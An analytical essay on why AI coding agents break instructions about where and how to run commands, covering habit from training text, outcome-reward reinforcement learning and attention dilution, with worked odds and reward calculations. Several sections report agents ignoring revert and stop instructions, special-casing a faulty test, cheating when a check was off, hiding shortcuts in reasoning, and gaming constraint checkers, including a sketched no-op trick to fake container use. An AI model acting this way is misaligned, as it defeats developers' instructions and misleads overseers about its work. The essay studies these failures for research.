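None of these four studies measures how often an agent told to "run all tests in the container" runs them on the host instead. ANCHOR and OctoBench couldn't have measured this, because both run their agents inside Docker containers from the start, where even a plain `pytest` command runs in the container.

Gloaguen and colleagues' earlier result, that agents use uv much more when the context file mentions it, comes close to measuring how often agents break instructions about wrappers. But a count of uv calls doesn't show how many plain `python` calls the same agents made.

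To measure how often agents break an instruction to use a container, researchers would need a machine where tests can run both in the container and on the host, and a context file that contains the instruction. They would need to confirm that the scaffold loaded the file, record every command, and divide the number of test runs on the host by the total number of test runs. Running the same tasks without the instruction would show what the agents do by default.

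ANCHOR's program for finding commands looks for text anywhere in the command, so a search for `pytest` would also find `docker compose exec app pytest`. It would count a test run in the container and a test run on the host as the same thing.

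## Are agents falling back on habits?

Language models learn to write commands from human-written text such as tutorials, README files and forum answers. Most of that text uses plain commands, such as `python` to run scripts, `npm install` to install packages and `pytest` to run tests. A project's own wrapper for these commands may appear nowhere outside the project. If habit causes drift, it does so because the plain command is much more familiar, and an instruction to use the wrapper has to override that strong default each time the agent writes a command.

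A narrower version of this explanation is that models lag behind new tools. Astral released uv in 2024, so examples in older text run Python without it. Months or years may pass before enough newer text reaches a model's training data. The mid-2025 cases in which Claude Code kept running plain `python` in uv projects fit this version. If it is right, the problem should fade as newer models are trained on more examples of uv. But a wrapper that only one company uses will never become common in training text, so habit could keep causing agents to bypass it.

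### A strong default against a clear instruction

The effect of a default is easiest to see in odds. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the effect of a prompt with Bayes' rule. The odds of a behavior after the model has read the prompt equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the prompt favors that behavior. For an instruction about commands, this gives

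odds of complying = default odds of complying × effect of the instruction.

Suppose that a model with no instruction writes `python` 99 times for every time it writes `uv run python`, so its default odds of complying are 1 to 99. Suppose also that the instruction multiplies those odds by 1,000. The new odds are 1,000 to 99, and the model complies with a probability of 1,000/1,099, or about 91%. In a session with 50 such commands, we would expect about 4.5 breaches. The same instruction has very different results with other defaults:

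| Default odds for plain `python` | Compliance per command | Expected breaches in 50 commands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 9 to 1 | 99.1% | 0.45 |
| 99 to 1 | 91.0% | 4.5 |
| 999 to 1 | 50.0% | 25 |

With even default odds, a developer would see one breach in about 20 sessions and might conclude that the agent is reliable. With odds of 99 to 1, fewer than one session in 100 would have no breaches.

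These numbers are an invention for the sake of the example. The figure of one session in 100 also assumes that each command is independent of the others, which is probably wrong. An agent's earlier commands stay in its context window, and Bigelow and colleagues found that a behavior becomes likelier as examples of it accumulate there. An agent that has already typed `uv run python` ten times has ten examples to copy. But a plain `python` command that worked is an example too, so one early slip could lead to more. (Their experiments used small models that answered questions, so it is a guess that the commands of a coding agent work the same way.)

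### What agents do without an instruction

There is some evidence that agents have a strong default for Python tools. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to use the pydevtools CLAUDE.md template for Python projects*, Claude Code falls back to `pip install` and bare `python` commands when it has no context file. Gloaguen and colleagues counted fewer than one use of uv per 100 tasks when the context file didn't mention it. Their containers for 138 of the tasks had uv installed, so its absence can't explain the low use there. But most of their tasks came from well-known older projects such as Django, where plain `python` may be the right choice.

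Different models have similar preferences among libraries. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, Python tasks that didn't name a library. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. They also favored established libraries over newer ones that were gaining popularity faster. The prompts required an external library, but the preferences were similar when the researchers relaxed this requirement. The researchers suggest training data as a likely cause, though they didn't measure it.

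A model's recommendations are a poor guide to its habits. When Twist and colleagues asked the models to list the best libraries or languages for a project, the lists only weakly predicted what the same models used in their code.

This matters for the common complaint that Claude Code runs npm in pnpm projects. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) prompted Claude Code 2,430 times in real repositories, using open-ended questions that named no tools. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that Claude Code recommended pnpm in 56.3% of 135 answers about package managers and npm in only 23%. So the agent doesn't seem to rate npm above pnpm. It could still type `npm install` out of habit, just as a model can recommend one library and import another, but these figures don't directly support the idea that npm is its default.

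### Rules that go against the default

An agent that runs the tests with `pytest` when a context file tells it to may not be following the instruction, because it would probably have run `pytest` anyway. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to separate these cases. It has 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. The rules appear where a real agent would find them, including the system prompt, context files, tool descriptions and the user's messages. Twelve models attempted every task three times, and the researchers scored 256 different rules.

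To find the defaults, the researchers ran the task with nine models without giving them the rule. A rule counted as going against the default if at least five of the nine did something other than what it requires. For many of the rules this test did not cover, the researchers relied on labels that people had assigned by judgment. Only 44% of the verdicts on rules against the default use labels from the test.

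All 12 models did worse on the rules that went against their defaults than on the rules overall. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results, following 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those that went against its defaults. The gap between the two scores ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points and averaged 5.8.

That comparison understates the difference, because the score for all rules includes the rules against the default, which account for 52% of the verdicts. Counted separately, the models followed about 72% of the rules against the default and about 84% of the rest, a gap of about 12 points.

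The accuracy of these percentages is doubtful because a language model, GPT-5.2, took part in about 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of 116 comparable verdicts, only slightly more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.163).

The evidence that a gap exists is stronger, because the gap also appears in the 5,013 verdicts where programs did all the checking. There, every model again scored lower on rules against the default than on all rules together, by 13.1 points on average. This is more than twice the gap for the full benchmark, but much of the difference arises because the score for all rules includes the rules against the default. These make up only a fifth of the machine-checked verdicts, so they lower the overall score much less. Comparing them with only the remaining rules gives a gap of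 about 16 points, not far from the 12 points in the full set. The machine-checked rules are also a different mix, with more rules about text patterns and command output.

Some gap would appear even if habits didn't make instructions harder to follow, because an agent that overlooks a rule will still pass if the rule matches its default and will usually fail if it doesn't. The 72% compliance rate is rather good news, since most models would break most of these rules without the instruction.

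Rules against the default may also be harder for reasons unrelated to habit. For example, one that requires an extra check after every change adds work. Typing `uv run python` takes hardly any more work than typing `python`, so the gap could be smaller for rules of this kind. Huang and colleagues say that their labels describe behavior, not what in training produced it. Largely the same rules were hard for all the models. Each model's rule-by-rule pass rates had an average correlation of 0.80 with the mean for all 12 models. Similar training text would produce this pattern, but so would rules that are hard for any model.

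The benchmark scores each rule once per run, as a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show how often an agent slips when a rule applies to many commands. Suppose a rule applies to ten commands in a run, slips are independent, and a single slip counts as a failure. A pass rate of 72% would mean that the agent followed the rule in about 97% of those commands.

### Mostly omissions, because most rules demand something

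Huang and colleagues also sorted the 8,440 failures by the type of rule the agent broke. In 77.1%, the agent left out a required action or fell short of a minimum. In another 20.8%, it did something forbidden or exceeded a limit, and the rest involved only preferences.

Agents fail at similar rates on rules that demand something (23.8%) and rules that forbid or limit something (20.8%). Comparing the number of failures instead would exaggerate the difference, because most of the rules in the benchmark demand an action, which gives agents more chances to leave one out.

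An environment rule can be written as a requirement or a prohibition. An agent that runs `pytest` on the host omits a required action if the rule is "run all tests in the container", and takes a forbidden one if the rule is "never run `pytest` on the host". The similar failure rates for the two forms give little reason to expect that switching from one to the other would help much. But those rates come from different rules, and a proper test would compare the same rule in both forms.

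### How firmly defaults hold

An agent may make the same choice every time and still abandon it as soon as someone asks it to. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ANCHOR, show this in *Precedent or Intent?*. They asked Claude Code and Codex CLI, each with two models, to add a feature to a small web application. The task involved six choices with two acceptable options each, such as whether to send an ID as a number or as text. With no relevant code to copy, the agents picked the same options in 359 of 360 runs.

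The agents followed the existing code instead of these defaults in 359 of 360 runs when all of that code used the opposite option. The researchers then tested written rules that contradicted all the existing code on two of the choices. When the rule was in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the agents wrote working code that followed it in all 60 runs.

They repeated the test in four open-source projects, where the rule told agents to wrap each response in a field called `data`. The agents don't do this by default, and the surrounding code didn't either. With the rule, 117 of 120 runs produced working code with the wrapped response, compared with none of 120 without it.

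These results allow a rough estimate of how strongly an instruction can shift the odds. A result of 0 in 120 suggests a true rate below about 2.5%, or odds of at most 1 to 39. With the rule, the odds of success were 117 to 3, or 39 to 1. The rule therefore multiplied the odds by about 1,500 or more, so the 1,000-fold shift in the earlier calculation isn't extravagant. (The estimate is rough because it pools four projects and two agents.)

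*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the context file asks for one convention and the code uses another. Each kind of convention appears in both directions, so in some projects the file asks for `print` and the code uses `logging`, and in others the reverse. An agent that always followed its habits would therefore match the file about half the time, but 90.1% of 720 choices matched it. The exceptions were choices about money and configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Habit may have contributed there, but the agent could also have had a good reason to keep the existing way of handling money.

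These experiments are strong evidence that agents can follow an instruction that goes against a firm default. They are weaker evidence against habit as a cause of occasional drift, because they test choices that an agent makes only once or a few times in a task. If an agent complied 97.5% of the time, as in the open-source projects, but had to make the choice at each of 50 commands, we would still expect it to break the instruction about once.

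In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used uv at least 160 times as often when the context file named it. Use of repository-specific tools rose from under 0.05 times per task to 2.5 when the file named them. A model can hardly know such tools well from its training, so they are close to the hard case of a company's own wrapper.

One weakness of the comparison is that a project whose context file mentions uv probably also uses uv elsewhere, where the agent might have learned of it. But Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the same tasks with and without a context file, and the agents used uv and the repository's own tools more often when they had one. So the file does change which commands agents run, though we can't tell from the counts how many plain `python` commands remained.

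Reasoning before acting might help a model override a habit. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this on 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against common training conventions, such as requests for advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English questions, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.2%, and the version that doesn't scored 40.3%. For the smaller Qwen3-30B, the scores were 49.2% and 30.4%.

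However, the category closest to programming, writing code without comments, showed no such benefit. The larger model scored 79.7% there with reasoning and 85.4% without. The test also involves single answers and no tools, so it is weak evidence of whether a coding agent would type fewer habitual commands if it thought for longer.

### Early and late in a session

The habit explanation fits well when an agent drifts at its first command. The wrong commands in the cases described earlier, such as the npm calls of Daniel_Welsh's agent and the `npm run compile` that VS Code's maintainers forbid, are common, as we would expect if agents learned them from training text. But this supports the habit explanation only where we know the scaffold loaded the rule, since an agent that never received the rule would run the same commands.

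Drift after a period of compliance is harder to explain by habit. A model's default doesn't grow stronger between the tenth command and the fortieth, because its training is already over. A constant chance of slipping can produce a first breach late in a session by luck, but it can't make breaches more frequent as the session goes on. The earlier result about accumulating examples suggests that an agent should become more reliable after using the right command many times. But the developer who reported that Claude Code sometimes runs `npm install` in pnpm projects noticed that it happened when the context got long.

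Habit may still determine which command an agent runs after it stops following the instruction for some other reason. For example, if an agent no longer takes account of the rule about uv, it will probably run `python` out of habit.

Researchers could test for habit directly by giving an agent opposite rules on the same tasks, requiring `uv run python` in half the runs and plain `python` in the other half. If habit is the main cause, nearly all the violations should occur in the runs that require uv, and they should be at least as common in the first few commands as in the last few.

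## Does reward for finished tasks teach agents to disregard the environment?

Models learn to write commands from human text, but developers also train coding agents by trial and error on programming tasks, which is called reinforcement learning. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, says that agents attempt tasks and learn from rewards that depend on whether they solved them.

If the reward depends only on the finished code, an attempt that bypasses the developer's wrapper can receive as much reward as one that uses it. According to the outcome-reward explanation, this teaches agents to finish tasks by any method that works, including methods the developer has ruled out.

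### One round of training

In simplified form, a round of training has four steps:

1. The model makes several separate attempts at the same programming task, reading files, running commands and editing code as it would in ordinary use.
2. A grading program runs tests on the code from each attempt. The attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward for the task from each attempt's reward, so better-than-average attempts get a positive score and the others a negative one.
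4. The training program adjusts the model to make the text of positive attempts more likely and the text of negative attempts less likely.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, works roughly this way. It also divides each score by the spread of the rewards, which changes the score's size but not its sign.

Suppose a context file tells the agent to run tests with `uv run pytest`, and the model makes eight attempts at one task. Four attempts use the wrapper, and two of them pass. The other four use plain `pytest`, and three of them pass. Five of the eight attempts earn 1, so the mean reward is 0.625. Each passing attempt scores 1 − 0.625 = +0.375 and each failing attempt scores −0.625, whichever command it used. But the averages for the two commands differ:

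| Command | Attempts | Passed | Average reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `uv run pytest` | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| `pytest` | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.125 |

The adjustment in step 4 applies to everything the model wrote in an attempt, including commands that had no effect on the result. Training therefore makes plain `pytest` a little more likely and the wrapper a little less likely, although nobody intended this.

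With only eight attempts, this difference could easily be luck. If both commands led to success 62.5% of the time, plain `pytest` would come out ahead in about 36% of such groups, the wrapper in another 36%, and the rest would be ties. Over thousands of tasks, these chance differences would largely cancel out, so an outcome reward steadily pushes a model towards drift only if the plain command leads to more passes on average.

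It might, because using the tools the environment provides can make a task harder to finish. A wrapper can be slow enough to use up the time limit, or fail because a service isn't running, while the command it wraps works straight away. An agent that repairs the wrapper also has less time to fix the bug it was given.

But an outcome reward can also discourage drift. In the `tomllib` example, the agent tested on a host with Python 3.12 and got a false pass. If the grading program had run its tests in the project's container, with Python 3.10, the attempt would have earned a reward of 0. A training task like this would teach the agent that testing in the container earns more reward. Drift has no effect on the outcome reward only when it leaves the graded result unchanged.

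### What a penalty would change

Developers could also subtract a penalty, *p*, from the reward of every attempt that skips the wrapper. In the example, the average reward for plain `pytest` falls to 0.75 − *p*, and the mean for all eight attempts falls to 0.625 − *p*/2. The average score for plain `pytest` is then

(0.75 − *p*) − (0.625 − *p*/2) = 0.125 − *p*/2.

This is zero when *p* is 0.25, and training favors the wrapper with any larger penalty. At 0.5, for example, the two averages in the table swap. The threshold is the difference between the two pass rates, so a task on which the plain command helps more needs a larger penalty.

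A penalty does nothing if all eight attempts skip the wrapper. Every reward and the mean fall by the same amount, so the scores don't change. If a model has a strong default habit and uses the wrapper in only one attempt in 100, a group of eight has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of including at least one attempt that uses it. Developers may have to show the model examples of the right command before a penalty can teach it much.

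### Training tasks with only one environment

Developers often run training attempts inside a single container with the project already installed. The agent starts in the container and can't reach the host, so it never chooses between them. An outcome reward from such tasks therefore can't directly teach the agent to prefer the host.

Rewarding finished tasks could still have an indirect effect. Plain `pytest` works in a container already set up for it, so the model may run it in thousands of successful attempts. Training would then strengthen the habit the model picked up from tutorials, and a developer watching the finished agent couldn't tell the two sources apart. The model might also learn a more general lesson, that finishing matters more than following instructions about how to finish, and apply it on a developer's machine where both environments exist.

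It is hard to say how far the current training of commercial models relies on outcome rewards, because their developers publish few details. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that rewards for coding models have typically depended on binary outcomes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that methods for training models to write code from a description share functional correctness as their basic reward. It recommends using rewards for the process only as an aid, and keeping them consistent with the final test results.

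Some newer rewards cover more than the final result. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a coding model gets a full test score only if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing that worked before. Its developers also penalize poor working practice throughout the trajectory and reward partial progress in failed attempts.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that gives partial credit for each requirement but falls to zero if the agent breaks protected behavior. The agent never sees the tests that grade the requested behavior, so it has to find its own evidence that the code works. This gives it a reason to test under the same conditions as the grading program, but not to use a particular wrapper if the plain command gives the same answer.

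### Agents that keep going when told to stop

In a set of experiments from 2026, researchers looked for signs that models pursue finished tasks for their own sake. They mainly studied DeepSeek v4 Pro but also tested others, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.7 Code and GPT-OSS-120B. In their most realistic task, an agent had to speed up a charting program. Earlier work had cut the time to draw a chart to about 250 milliseconds, and the agent had to get it below 150 without changing how the chart looked. Most models succeeded about one time in three.

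The instructions also required an agent that missed the target to leave its proposed change as a draft and revert its work. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code kept their work anyway. DeepSeek's written reasoning included both the instruction to revert and the objection that reverting would lose its progress.

The researchers also interrupted agents that were just short of the target to tell them that the project no longer needed the change, that the branch would be deleted that night, and that no further work was necessary. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept optimizing. Gemini did so even when asked to end the session immediately.

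We would expect this if training had taught models to value finishing a task over following an instruction. But Gemini also broke an instruction when it had hardly any task to finish. When a user asked what was in a folder and told it not to explore elsewhere, it frequently looked elsewhere anyway. The researchers attribute this behavior to curiosity, and a drive to pass tests would not explain it.

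Another experiment let the agent read the script that would calculate its reward, and varied how that script scored failed tests. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly required the function to reject 7. When a single failed test reduced the reward to zero, the agent wrote special code to pass the faulty test more than ten times as often as when the script gave partial credit. The experiment changed the reward the agent expected in that session, not the reward used in its training. Still, an all-or-nothing reward seems to encourage shortcuts, at least in this model.

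The experiments also show that some of this behavior depends on whether the work will be checked. In one run of the charting task, DeepSeek v4 Pro met the time limit by changing how the chart looked, after noting that the automatic check for such changes was off. This happened in only 2 of 77 runs. The researchers replayed the run many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the check was working again, the cheating stopped. A notice that the check was still off had little effect, so mentioning the check was not enough to stop the cheating.

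A similar experiment could help distinguish habit from a learned preference for finishing. Researchers could tell an agent that someone will review its commands, then measure whether environment drift falls. An agent that skips the container because it expects nobody to notice should change its behavior, while one that types `pytest` out of habit should change less. The announcement would also remind the agent of the rule, so a comparison group would need the reminder without the mention of review.

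None of these experiments compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show where the behavior came from. Their instructions also differ from a typical environment rule. An agent told to revert its work has to give up on the task, whereas one told to run `uv run pytest` can still finish it, so an agent that refuses to give up may still be willing to use a wrapper.

### Models without the reinforcement learning

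Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared models more directly. It started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had learned only to predict text, then trained them to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It compared these with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

The two groups scored similarly on a range of safety tests. In one test, a coding agent had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script it couldn't edit, and was scored on how often it cheated. The similarity surprised the team, which warns against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

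This counts against the outcome-reward explanation, because such rewards seem more likely to teach a model to cheat on a timing test than to use the wrong package manager. If reinforcement learning hardly affected cheating, it may hardly have affected the choice of package manager either. However, some of the fine-tuning examples may have come from models that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the new models could have copied its effects without going through it themselves. The test also contained no instruction about where to run commands.

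### Rewarding the route as well as the result

If rewarding only results leads agents to break rules, a reward that also depends on how they reach those results should reduce violations. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents on small artificial tasks with rules that had no effect on the final result, such as reading something before changing it or not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for violations brought the violation rate close to zero, and the success rate stayed high.

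The agents with the penalty took about three times as many productive actions as the others, so they weren't avoiding the penalty by doing very little. The results come from three training runs with different random seeds, and the tasks are much simpler than work on a real repository.

This is the closest published experiment to the eight-attempt example. It shows that agents can become good at a task without learning to respect rules that don't affect the reward. It is weaker evidence that outcome rewards cause violations, because the agents might have broken the rules just as often before training. A penalty can also correct a bad habit whatever its origin, including one learned from tutorials.

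*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines a similar reward as task success minus a penalty of λ for each forbidden tool call. In one version of the method, the researchers sample many attempts and fine-tune the model only on those that succeeded without a forbidden call, instead of calculating this reward.

This filter would keep two of the eight attempts, both of which used the wrapper. A filter for success alone would keep five, three of which used plain `pytest`. Fine-tuning on those five would raise the share of plain commands in the model's examples from 50% to 60%, so the problem isn't specific to one training algorithm.

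Researchers have to decide how much to reward compliance. *AgentLTL* (2026), which trains tool-using agents to follow set procedures, bases half of the reward on compliance, a quarter on the correct answer, and a quarter on how closely the agent's tool calls match a reference run. If two agents' tool calls are equally close to the reference, one that follows the procedure but gets the wrong answer therefore earns more than one that gets the right answer but doesn't follow the procedure.

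Rewarding agents for matching a reference run is risky. *TIER* (2026) reports that such rewards fail on longer chains of tool calls because they penalize valid alternatives. For example, a project's `make test` command might call `docker compose exec app pytest`, so both would run the tests in the container. If the reference run contained only the longer command, an agent that used `make test` would lose reward. A check on where pytest ran would treat both commands the same.

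Other rewards cover general working practice. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a model to write criteria for each task, including whether the agent avoids repeating useless tests and takes a reasonable number of steps. *Agent trajectories as programs* offers a way to reward patterns in the sequence of actions, such as alternating between edits and tests. An agent could score well on all of these while still working on the host.

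If every training task required uv and rewarded the agent for using it, the agent might develop a habit of using uv, even in projects that forbid it. To teach the agent to follow the instruction, training would have to vary it, with some tasks requiring uv, others plain `python`, and others a script the model has never seen.

### Rewarding constraints in written answers

Researchers have more experience rewarding models for following instructions about written answers, such as length limits or required keywords. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 22,000 requests, which had an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checked the constraints on length, format and keywords, and a language model judged the others, such as style. The reward was the average of the two results.

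One of the models, TULU 3 SFT, satisfied every constraint in 68.4% of the prompts in IFEval, a common benchmark, before training and 84.5% after. Its score on a benchmark of instructions in system prompts rose from 33.2% to 54.7%, although the training data contained only single requests. Its mathematical ability didn't suffer. So models can learn a fairly general skill of following instructions and apply it to kinds of standing instructions they weren't trained on. Whether this would carry over to commands late in a long coding session is an open question.

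The training probably worked in part because the models could already comply some of the time. Before training, the chance of at least one fully compliant answer in 64 tries was more than 20% higher than in a single try. Training therefore had compliant attempts to reward, unlike in the case where all eight attempts skip the wrapper.

Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints can make its answers worse. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five small model configurations this way. Average compliance rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality, which a language model rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The models had learned to satisfy the checking program without properly answering the question.

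Large models can behave like this too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question and told to include exactly five numbers in its answer, it replied with little more than the numbers 0 to 4. The answer met the constraint but scored 2 out of 10 for quality, whereas the model had scored 9.33 without the constraint.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a request *x*, constraints *c* and a response *y*,

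log p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log p(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log p(*y* | *x*) + a constant.

The first term on the right measures how well the response satisfies the constraints. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had made only the request. A checking program measures only the first term, so training can raise it at the expense of the second.

Simply adding the second term to the reward let the models cheat in a new way. They learned to write highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases, which scores well on likelihood but doesn't answer the request. Yoon and colleagues therefore designed CALIF, which rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. Usually, the two answers' likelihoods set the bottom and top of the range. A response inside the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it satisfies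 at least one constraint. A response below the range gets only the ordinary reward for constraints, and one above it gets no reward.

With CALIF, average compliance reached 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59. The models lost more than half of the gain in compliance but kept answering the questions.

Peng and colleagues saw no such damage, perhaps because they tested general quality mostly on ordinary requests. Yoon and colleagues rated answers to requests with constraints, where a worse answer can make the constraints easier to meet. Peng and colleagues also used a language model during training to judge whether answers met constraints on content and style, which may have reduced the reward for empty answers.

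A coding agent could cheat on an environment rule in a similar way. Suppose the reward includes a bonus if `docker compose exec` appears in the trajectory. The agent could run `docker compose exec app true`, which does nothing and succeeds, and then run every test on the host. To prevent this, the check has to cover each test run, and most of the reward still has to come from solving the task.

The check should also be based on what the agent did, not on what it wrote about it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.

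The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the increase.

By the same logic, if developers penalized an agent for reporting that it had tested on the host, it might learn to leave that out. Users would then lose one of the few signs of drift they can easily see. A penalty based on the recorded commands doesn't have this weakness.

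### Better agents finish more and obey more

Results from ANCHOR, the benchmark of rules for coding tasks, seem to count against the outcome-reward explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that agents that solved more tasks also passed more of the rule checks. The rank correlation was 0.87 across 14 combinations of model and scaffold and 0.91 across all 19, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the agents identically. If agents usually succeeded by ignoring rules, we would expect a negative correlation.

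Adding the rules also hardly changed the average success rate, and none of the 14 combinations lost more than 4.1 percentage points. If following the rules had seriously hindered the agents, those that followed most of the rules should have lost more.

But a correlation across models doesn't show how rewarding finished tasks changes any one model. Suppose model A solves 30% of its tasks and follows 50% of the rules, while model B solves 45% and follows 70%. Rewarding B for finished tasks might have raised its success rate from 35% to 45% but cut the share of rules it follows from 80% to 70%. B would still beat A on both measures. A company that can afford a better model can also afford more training in following instructions, which would produce a positive correlation whatever the effect of rewarding finished tasks.

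Zhu and colleagues also compare solved and failed tasks within each model, which is harder to dismiss. In 13 of 18 combinations, agents passed every check more often on tasks they solved than on tasks they failed. The average difference was only 1.74 percentage points, but most of these agents did not break rules more often when they succeeded.

This comparison has its own weakness, because the solved and failed tasks were different, and an easy task may leave an agent more room to follow the rules while fixing the bug. Training scores depend on differences between attempts at the same task, so breaking a rule could still improve an attempt's score even if compliance and success go together across tasks. The result also covers only whether an agent passed all of the roughly ten checks per task, few of which concern the environment.

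Without training a model, researchers could test whether an outcome reward would favor following an environment rule or breaking it. They could have an agent attempt each task many times with the rule in force, then compare the pass rates of attempts that followed it and attempts that didn't. If the attempts that broke the rule passed no more often, the reward would not consistently favor drift on those tasks.

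### The training comparison that would settle it

To test this explanation, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on the same tasks with different rewards. Both the host and the container should be able to run the tests, so that the agent has a real choice, and the instructions should require one of them. One copy would get a reward for passing the tests, and another would get the same reward minus a penalty for each test run in the wrong environment. The researchers would then measure the rate of drift per command in both copies and the original model, using projects and wrappers that never appeared in training.

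The most important comparison is between the original model and the copy trained only on outcomes. If the copy drifts more often, the reward has taught it to drift. If both drift equally often, the reward has only failed to correct a habit the model already had, even if the penalty works perfectly in the other copy.

Another variation would test the mechanism in the eight-attempt example. The researchers could train some copies with an unreliable container, so that running tests on the host leads to more passes, and others with a container that always works and a host that has the wrong version of Python. An outcome reward should increase drift in the first group and reduce it in the second. If drift changed by the same amount in both, the difference in pass rates could not be the cause.

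## Does the agent lose sight of the instruction?

An agent that runs `pytest` on the host after an hour of using the container may seem to have forgotten the rule, for several possible reasons. The agent may never have read the file that contains the rule. It may have read the rule and then so much code and test output that the rule lost its influence. Or compaction may have left the rule out of its summary.

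It isn't environment drift if the agent never received the rule, though the other two cases can be. All three look much the same from outside, and a label like ANCHOR's "not perceived" can't distinguish them.

### Rules in files the agent never opens

Some open-source projects now have rules about contributions made with AI, such as bans, disclosure requirements, or checks that must run first. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents find such rules on their own. They gave 106 real issues from 49 repositories to four combinations of model and scaffold and recorded which files the agents opened.

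The agents opened the file with the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. In 242 of the 248 runs that ended in a violation, the agent never opened the file.

These figures concern files that the scaffold doesn't load automatically, such as CONTRIBUTING.md. A scaffold that supports AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md puts the file's text into the prompt, so the agent doesn't need to open it. The 347 runs exclude 19 tasks whose rule was already in such a file. The agent has to decide to open CONTRIBUTING.md, and a request to fix a bug gives it little reason to. If "run the tests in the container" appears only in a contributor guide, most agents will probably miss it.

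Yang and colleagues also tried copying the rule word for word into AGENTS.md. This led agents to disclose the AI's help more often. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did so in 77% of runs, up from 37%. But copying the rule hardly helped when it was about running checks, which is more like an environment rule. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex ran a required check in 1 of 25 runs without the copied rule and in 2 of 26 with it. When the researchers then sent Codex a message naming the rule it had broken, it ran the checks in all 27 runs.

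So the model could follow the rule but rarely did when the rule was in a loaded file. The message came later in the session than the file, which fits the idea that older text loses influence. But the message also stated directly that the agent had made a mistake, so the timing may not have mattered.

A context file may not load until partway through a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, notes that Claude Code reads a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md file when it works with files in that directory. If the rule to use the container is in `tests/CLAUDE.md`, an agent that edits only `src/` and then runs the whole test suite may not have received it.

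### How attention could dilute a rule

A language model chooses each token using a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes. The model gives every earlier token a score for its relevance at that moment and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, then

weight of token *i* = e^*s*ᵢ ÷ (the sum of e^*s* over all tokens).

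Each new token adds to the sum, so an earlier token's attention weight shrinks unless its score rises. This is the basis for the idea that a long context dilutes an instruction.

Suppose that a rule takes up 20 tokens with a score of 4 each, and that every other token has a score of 0. Each token of the rule then weighs e⁴, or about 55, times as much as an ordinary token. With 10,000 other tokens in the context, the rule's share of the attention is

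20e⁴ ÷ (20e⁴ + 10,000) ≈ 1,092 ÷ 11,092 ≈ 9.8%.

With 200,000 other tokens, the share falls to 0.5%:

| Other tokens | Rule's share of attention | Score needed to keep a 9.8% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.8% | 4.0 |
| 50,000 | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 7.0 |

The last column shows why trained models need not behave this way. Because the score is an exponent, raising it from 4 to 7 makes up for a context 20 times as long. The score also depends on what the model is writing, so a rule about tests could get almost no weight while the agent edits a function and a lot when it starts to type a test command. A model also calculates attention in many separate units called heads, so a few heads that reliably pick out instructions might be enough.

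Text that competes with the rule may also matter more than irrelevant text. If the session contained 200 tokens of plain test commands that also scored 4, together they would get ten times as much weight as the rule, even in a short session.

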